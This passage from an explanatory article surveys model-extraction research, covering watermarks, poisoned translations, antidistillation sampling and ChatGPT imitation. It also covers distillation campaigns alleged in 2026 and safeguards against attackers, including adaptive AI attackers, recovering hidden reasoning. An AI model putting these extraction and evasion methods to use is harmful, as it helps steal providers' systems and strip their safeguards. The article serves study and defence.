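| Digits from single words | 0.65 | below 0.0001 | −0.7 |
| Digits from two-word sequences | 0.64 | below 0.0001 | −0.5 |
| Digits from three-word sequences | 0.54 | above 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Digits from whole sentences | 0.54 | above 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Spelling | 1.00 | below 0.0001 | −0.5 |
| Synonyms | 0.87 | below 0.0001 | −0.1 |

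A copy can easily learn to prefer one spelling, but it can generalise almost nothing from a preference that depends on digits computed from a whole sentence. The single-word version of the older method therefore passed to the copy best, but Venugopal and colleagues had found that version the least reliable because of its false alarms.

The low probabilities for spelling and synonyms also need some caution because the test treats every word as a separate coin toss. A writer who spells "color" the American way once will normally do so every time. If the 40 words in the example were repetitions of only five different ones, an innocent system that always used American spelling would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five choices, and so all 40 words. The evidence is much better when the list is long and no single word dominates.

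Unlike planted answers, this method doesn't require the provider to store queries, and customers get a correct word that is at worst slightly unusual. He and colleagues report that the test still worked when less than 10% of a copier's training data carried the watermark. But anyone who compares the API's vocabulary with that of ordinary text may notice a consistent preference for rare synonyms. *CATER* (2022) proposes hiding the pattern by making the preferred word depend on a condition, such as the grammar of the surrounding words. If each neighbouring word could belong to one of ten types, a rule about one neighbour would leave ten possible conditions to check, while a rule about three would leave a thousand. Most of the suspicious patterns a copier found would then be unrelated to the watermark.

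The watermark can still be lost. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that rely on subtle patterns in text as brittle, because rephrasing the text often removes the patterns. A watermark in the wording is therefore most likely to catch a copier who doesn't expect one. Detecting it, like detecting planted answers, requires access to the copy or at least to text the copy has written.

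### Sending a translation that teaches the wrong thing

Wallace and colleagues tried to make the copy worse by replacing some translations with others that are nearly as good for a reader but less useful for training. They adapted the idea from prediction poisoning, which defends classifiers by altering the probabilities they return. The original calculation would have needed far too much computing power for translation, where each step involves a choice among thousands of word pieces.

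When a copy trains on a sentence, it computes the gradient of its loss with respect to its parameters, then moves them a short distance in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient for the victim's original translation and g̃ the gradient for an alternative. The angle α between them is given by

cos α = (g · g̃) / (|g| |g̃|).

The numerator is the dot product of the two gradients, and |g| is the length of g. For a small step of fixed length, the copy's progress towards the original translation is proportional to cos α. At 0°, training on the alternative produces as much progress as training on the original would. At 60° it produces half as much, and at 90° none. Beyond 90°, the step makes the copy less likely to produce the original translation.

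The provider doesn't know the copier's parameters, so it can't compute these gradients exactly. To approximate them, Wallace and colleagues replaced the copy with ten versions of a Transformer translation model, saved at different points in its training.

1. The victim translates the sentence as usual.
2. It produces 100 alternative translations, 20 by each of five methods. Some of these methods look for the most probable translations, and others draw words partly at random.
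3. The provider discards every alternative whose BLEU score, measured against the original translation, is below a threshold.
4. It computes the gradients of the remaining alternatives on the stand-in models and selects the one with the largest angle.
5. It returns that alternative if the angle is larger than average. Otherwise, or if no alternative passed the threshold, it returns the original.

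The threshold limits how far the returned text can differ from the original. In one example from the study, the victim's translation is "other places in the country had similar rooms." The BLEU scores below count the full stop as a word.

| Alternative | BLEU against the original | Passes a threshold of |
|---|---|---|
| some other places in the country had similar rooms. | 88 | 70 or 80 |
| other sites in the country had similar rooms. | 75 | 70 |
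| another place in the country had similar rooms. | 73 | 70 |

A lower threshold gives the provider more alternatives, and so a better chance of finding one with a large angle, but it also allows worse translations. The third alternative changes several places to a single place, which lowers the BLEU score only slightly.

In the result that Wallace and colleagues highlight, the defence lowered the copy's score by 1.8 BLEU points, from 34.5 to 32.7, and the victim's by 0.8, from 34.6 to 33.8. The victim's lead therefore grew from 0.1 to 1.1 points. Simply offering a worse translation system would have lowered both scores equally. Still, the victim lost almost half as many points as the copy, and many readers might not notice a lead of about one BLEU point.

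The defence more clearly affected how closely the copy resembled the victim and how often attacks transferred. Wallace and colleagues used copies made at each threshold to build malicious nonsense attacks, then tested those attacks on the victim.

| BLEU threshold | Similarity of copy to victim (BLEU) | Original translation returned | Attacks that transferred | Added transfer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
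| No defence | 69.7 | 100% | 38.0% | – |
| 90 | 63.9 | 72.8% | 32.5% | 21% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 62.3% | 29.5% | 32% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 71.1% | 27.0% | 42% |

The last column reconstructs Wallace and colleagues' estimate that the defence prevents about 20 to 40% of the extra errors an attacker gains from a copy. Copying raised the transfer rate from 11.5% to 38%, an increase of 26.5 percentage points. A threshold of 90 reduced the transfer rate by 5.5 points, or 21% of that increase, and a threshold of 70 reduced it by 11 points, or 42%.

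The estimate depends heavily on the 11.5%, which is probably too low. If the rate without copying were 20%, copying would have added only 18 percentage points, and the defence would have removed 31 to 61% of that increase. With either rate, more than a quarter of the attacks still transferred at the strictest setting. The difference at the threshold of 90 may be partly due to chance, since it comes from a single copy and a test of 400 sentences.

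The experiment also favoured the defence, because the copy was a Transformer trained on the same source sentences as the victim, and the ten stand-ins were Transformers too. Wallace and colleagues didn't test the defence against a copy that had another design or was trained on other queries, or against a copier who knew about it. They say the defence needs more work before it can run at scale, because the provider has to generate 100 translations and compute their gradients for each sentence. Every customer gets the altered output, as with the random answers and planted errors.

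### Antidistillation sampling

A similar idea returned in 2025 for large language models that write out their reasoning before answering. These reasoning traces are valuable training data because a smaller model can learn from each step. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to make the traces less useful to a model trained on them, while the original model still gets its answers right. They don't cite the translation defence, but both methods compute gradients on a stand-in for the copier's model and favour text that would harm its training.

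Antidistillation sampling adjusts a language model's probabilities before it draws each token. The chance of choosing token x becomes proportional to

exp(log p(x) / τ + λΔ(x)),

where p(x) is the model's own probability for the token and τ is the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. Δ(x) estimates how much training on x would increase a stand-in student's loss on a chosen task, such as mathematics. The provider sets λ to decide how much this counts.

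Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%, at a temperature of 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "thus", the adjusted probabilities are about 36% and 64%. The sentence reads equally well with either word, but the model now writes "thus", which is worse for the student, more often.

Computing Δ directly would mean training the stand-in on every token in the vocabulary and retesting it each time. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They first compute g, the gradient of the stand-in's loss on the task, and make a second version of the stand-in whose parameters θ have moved slightly along g, which makes it worse at the task. The estimate is then

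Δ(x) ≈ [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε,

where p now means the stand-in's probability and ε is a small number. A token gets a high value if the worsened version finds it more probable than the original version does. The provider computes g once, then runs both versions for each new token.

In the main experiments, the protected model had seven billion parameters, and the stand-in and the real student had three billion each. The student came from a different model family than the stand-in, so the method did not depend on guessing the copier's model correctly. Savani and colleagues looked for the point at which training on the traces made the student worse than no training at all. At that point, the protected model still solved about 70% of the problems with antidistillation sampling, compared with about 20% when they only raised the temperature.

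These accuracy figures are a poor guide to how readable the traces are. In an example from a setting where the model solved 82.0% of the problems, the reasoning is normal apart from a few stray words near the end. At 70.8%, a trace about the price of paintings opens with many repetitions of the word "fiber" and a statement that the model's main role is to provide a kind of computer request, but the model then solves the problem correctly. At 28.4%, most of the trace is gibberish in a mixture of languages.

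Later papers concentrate on this weakness. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the method often produces ungrammatical text, meaningless tokens and loops, and proposes a version that is harder to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch to another language after an English question. It argues that tests of such defences must cover the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, and objects to the extra computation that the stand-in requires. Two other proposals, *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), let the model reason normally, then rewrite the trace before the customer sees it.

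The damage to the student may not last. Javaheri and colleagues trained a small student on traces from antidistillation sampling, then continued its training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are correct. They tested settings that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The students were initially worse than one trained on normal traces, but after the extra training the gap almost disappeared at the two milder settings. It remained at the strongest setting, where the teacher was so inaccurate that its traces would have been of little use to anyone.

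Javaheri and colleagues tested only a student with half a billion parameters, and only on mathematics, so larger models may behave differently. Their result is still discouraging for the defence, because they consider even the 10% loss of accuracy too high for a commercial service. Wallace and colleagues tested their copies immediately after training on the altered translations, so it is also unknown whether the difference of 1.8 BLEU points would have remained after further training on other data.

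## Which findings held for large language models

The models that researchers copied in 2019 and 2020 each did one job. A large language model such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, answers questions, writes programs and translates, so there is much more to copy. Of five findings from the earlier work, the one that held up best was that the copier's own pretrained model matters most. Three others held with qualifications: a copier needs only the model's answers, copying is cheap, and defences slow copiers down but don't stop them. The finding that nonsense works as queries hardly carried over.

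### Imitating ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, several groups had fine-tuned public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Eric Wallace (who had also led the translation study) and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

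"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" distinguishes between copying ChatGPT on one task and copying it broadly, and uses a separate data set for each. The single task was Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about topics covered by Wikipedia. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten real questions and answers and had it write about 6,000 similar ones. They gathered the broad data without querying ChatGPT, because its users had already posted so many of its answers online. They collected about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a published comparison of ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

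The copies started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, or from Meta's LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion. The table shows the LLaMA models' exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| Model | No imitation | Broad data | Narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

On Natural Questions, the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while the broad data made both LLaMA models worse. The models trained on broad data also did not improve on a set of exam questions or a programming test. Some of the score changes on Natural Questions may come from answer format. Exact match penalises a wordy answer even if it contains the right name, and the models saw no sample answers in this test, so the narrow data may have helped partly by teaching them to reply in a few words.

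Human raters, however, judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The raters were about 70 paid workers, who compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Gudibande and colleagues traced the high ratings to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the copy with the most training data 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original LLaMA to 98% for that copy. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's layout of overview, list and summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

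For the copies of ChatGPT, the human ratings were misleading, and automatic tests exposed the problem. Using the stronger model GPT-4 as the judge didn't help, because its ratings followed the same pattern as the human ones. The translation study had the opposite weakness, since it relied on an automatic score and had no human readers.

The two copies used similar amounts of text, so quantity doesn't explain why only one came close to matching its victim. The largest set of ChatGPT data had 150 million tokens, and the English sentences that Wallace and colleagues sent to each translation service came to about 160 million, at roughly four characters per token. That was enough to nearly match a commercial system at translating English into German, but the ChatGPT data was spread over everything people ask ChatGPT, and the copy learned little more than its style.

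Birch and colleagues tested narrow copying again in 2023, when they repeated the SQuAD attack on ChatGPT under the name Model Leeching. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) describes the attack's four stages: designing prompts, collecting the answers, training a copy, and using the copy to look for weaknesses in the original. This combines the BERT and translation studies in one procedure. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) includes Model Leeching in a benchmark of attacks and defences, along with Kim and Rush's method of training on finished sentences, which Wallace and colleagues had used to copy translation systems.

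### The copier's starting model

In the BERT experiments, a copier who started from the smaller BERT lost about five points when copying BERT-large. Gudibande and colleagues found that the quality of ChatGPT copies also depended on the starting model. More broad imitation data barely changed the copies' scores, but larger starting models steadily improved them. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 with no imitation data, two points less than the 7-billion-parameter model after training on narrow imitation data. The researchers used size as a stand-in for quality and tried only three starting models, so the experiment can't show which features of a better model help.

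They argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. If so, training a weak model on a strong model's answers can do harm by teaching the weak model to guess confidently when it lacks the facts behind an answer.

The two periods differed in who had the better pretrained model. The provider of a fine-tuned BERT and its copier could both download the same one, whereas OpenAI kept ChatGPT's to itself. Gudibande and colleagues describe earlier copies as trained from scratch, which is true of the translation copies but not of the BERT ones. Even so, their advice to companies fits the BERT results well. They say a company that fine-tunes a public model on private data is comparatively easy to copy, while one with a much better pretrained model is safer.

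That protection lasts only while the copier's pretrained model is weaker. The same paper concludes that when the two models are equally capable, one group can easily copy the other's behaviour. By 2026 the suspected copiers had models far more capable than the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that in February of that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of copying, and that all three ranked among the top 15 on a widely used performance leaderboard. The finding that imitation teaches mostly style may therefore not apply to them.

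### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and gives separate figures for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
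| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek's count is lower than the 392,702 queries in the standard MNLI attack, although an exchange about a program may be hundreds of times longer than a pair of short sentences. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions or the counts.

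Other American developers made similar accusations. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* recounts that Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and that OpenAI sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to obtain its models' protected reasoning, which a model writes for itself before answering and customers don't see. The operators didn't break OpenAI's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

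The number of requests OpenAI reported for that campaign doesn't show how much reasoning anyone obtained, because the attempts were "not necessarily successful", as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* quotes the company. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later connected related activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one operation.

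The US government also took up the issue. In a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, the science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged coordinated campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a September warning that six China-based companies had drawn capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

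China rejected the allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). None of the three companies named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published its account. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

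Whether the conduct was unusual is also disputed. *The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects by a researcher who helps build the open Olmo models, argues that developers everywhere train on other companies' outputs and that using closed APIs for this has always been a grey area. Olmo was trained partly on the outputs of closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron largely on those of Chinese models. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) says the conduct that the American companies reported breached their terms of service, and therefore a contract. Google's terms already banned similar conduct in 2019.

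Nobody has shown publicly how much the accused companies gained. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. Its claim needs independent support because it competes with these companies and uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, calls the size of the benefit the core question. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the victim's answers, in a comparison similar to the one in the BERT experiments.

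### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

The early studies found that an attacker could copy a model without seeing its output probabilities. Providers of large language models can also withhold the reasoning that a model produces before its answer. The campaign that OpenAI described sought this reasoning, which suggests that answers alone are not always enough to copy a model.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of how much a student model gains from seeing the original model's reasoning. The researchers started every training run from the same pretrained student. Some students learned from what customers can see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. Others saw the exact reasoning. The tasks were programming and defensive cybersecurity.

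OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports mixed results. After the first round of training, student models trained on the exact reasoning usually did better than the others. After further training, they stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested and fell behind the others with less. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning could limit the transfer of hacking skills.

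Visible output was therefore good training material even without the hidden reasoning. This broadly agrees with the early finding, but the visible output here includes summaries of the reasoning, which give a student model much more information than a sentiment label does. The study also covers only one field and comes from a company that sells access to the model and has an incentive to keep the model's reasoning private.

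Companies also worry that a copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's restrictions. Anthropic considers illicit copies unlikely to keep such safeguards. However, Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that their copies produced less toxic text when trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they also learned when to decline. The two claims are compatible. A copy will probably reproduce some refusals if they stay in its training data, but a copier who wants a model without restrictions can delete them, and one who collects only answers to harmless programming questions may never receive any.

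### What copying costs now

Copying the BERT classifiers would have cost a few hundred dollars, and copying Google's German translations would have cost about $13,000. The broad ChatGPT data cost nothing in API fees because other people had already paid for the answers or got them for free.

The campaigns of 2026 were probably much more expensive, though no one has published a figure. At an assumed average of one cent per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $160,000, and at ten cents they would cost $1.6 million. Long programming sessions could cost more. As a rough check, Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports Anthropic's statement that it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million, though some of that traffic may have come from honest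 customers.

Queries also make up a smaller share of the total cost of copying than they used to. Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires access to advanced chips, whereas fine-tuning BERT took far less computing. Copying is still cheap for a competitor, because even several million dollars is little beside the hundreds of billions that American companies have invested in AI. But a student could no longer copy a leading system for the price of a laptop, except perhaps on one narrow task.

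### Queries that make sense

This later work has no obvious counterpart to the queries made of random words. Gudibande and colleagues used real conversations and questions that resembled real ones. Anthropic describes the prompts in the 2026 campaigns as carefully written, each aimed at a particular ability. The think tank CNAS also notes in a 2026 report that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many.

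Random words work less well for copying a chatbot than for copying a BERT classifier. The classifier has to choose one of its labels even when the input is gibberish, but a chatbot can reply that it doesn't understand. The SQuAD 2.0 model, which could decline to answer, was already hard to copy with random words. Random words also can't describe a programming problem, so the answers would contain no programming to learn from.

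A defence that looks for nonsense queries is therefore of little use against these campaigns. Anthropic says a single prompt from one of them may look harmless, but thousands of variations on it from coordinated accounts reveal the copying. Its detection systems therefore look for patterns across accounts. Judging queries together would have helped against false alarms in the BERT setting, but it is now necessary for detecting the copying at all.

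Copiers still try to get the most from each query, as Dai and colleagues did with a few hundred Wikipedia sentences. *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a defence that tries to trap copiers who seek out the most informative queries.

### Safeguards and their limits

The early studies expected copiers to get around limits by spreading their queries over many accounts or addresses, and Anthropic says they have done so. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week during 2026 and saw copying attempts become more frequent over the summer.

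In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by 90 to 99%. The figure refers to hidden reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic as saying that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. A copier can still collect ordinary answers. Even for reasoning, a campaign that used to yield a million examples would yield between 10,000 and 100,000. The narrow ChatGPT experiment needed only 6,000 short questions and answers, though harder skills may well need far more.

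OpenAI reported a larger improvement in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company tested the system with six AI models that adapted their attacks to its responses, and measured how often they recovered hidden reasoning.

| Reasoning that the attackers sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

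If attempts succeed independently, each success takes about two attempts on average at a 54.0% success rate and 500 at a 0.2% rate. The lower rate makes copying slower and easier to notice, but still possible. A human attacker might also find a method that the six models didn't. Both companies' figures come from internal evaluations, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long its safeguards will withstand new methods, according to Clubic.

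Defenses against copying also continue to block some honest customers. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, but when copiers are rare, many of the blocked requests can come from honest customers even at that rate. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer receives no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. Some honest customers will therefore pay for requests blocked by mistake, and several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

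Anthropic said in February that it was working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Wallace and colleagues had the same aim when they altered translations, as did Savani and colleagues with antidistillation sampling.

None of these measures stops a copier who never contacts the provider. According to Tom's Hardware, some developers buy logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. The provider sees only ordinary customers. This gap has existed since at least 2023, when the broad ChatGPT data came from conversations that users had shared for free.

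### Resemblance and influence

The early studies influenced later research. Gudibande and colleagues cite both studies, and two of those colleagues, Eric Wallace and Dawn Song, had also worked on the translation study. *Let Them Steal* lists Krishna and colleagues among its predecessors, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the follow-up work on typing errors and private details in BERT classifiers.

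There is no comparable published evidence that the early studies led to the later campaigns. The studies showed publicly that copying a model through its answers could work, and the campaigns resemble them in outline. But Anthropic's February post mentions neither study and describes distillation as a standard method that developers routinely use on their own models. A company that already distills its own models would not need a paper on BERT to think of training on a competitor's answers.

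| | BERT study, 2019 | Translation study, 2020 | Campaigns alleged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Simulated services built on BERT-large | Live systems of Google, Bing and Systran | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models |
| Queries | Random words, or text built from Wikipedia | Real sentences | Meaningful prompts aimed at particular skills |
| Information sought | Labels, probabilities or short answers for one task | Translations in one language direction | Coding, tool use and reasoning, including hidden reasoning |
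| Scale | Up to about 3.9 million queries per copy | About 4.5 million sentences per service for German | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, by Anthropic's count in February |
| Who did the copying | Researchers, using models they had trained themselves | Researchers, who deleted the copies afterwards | Chinese AI companies, according to US companies and agencies; China rejects the claims |
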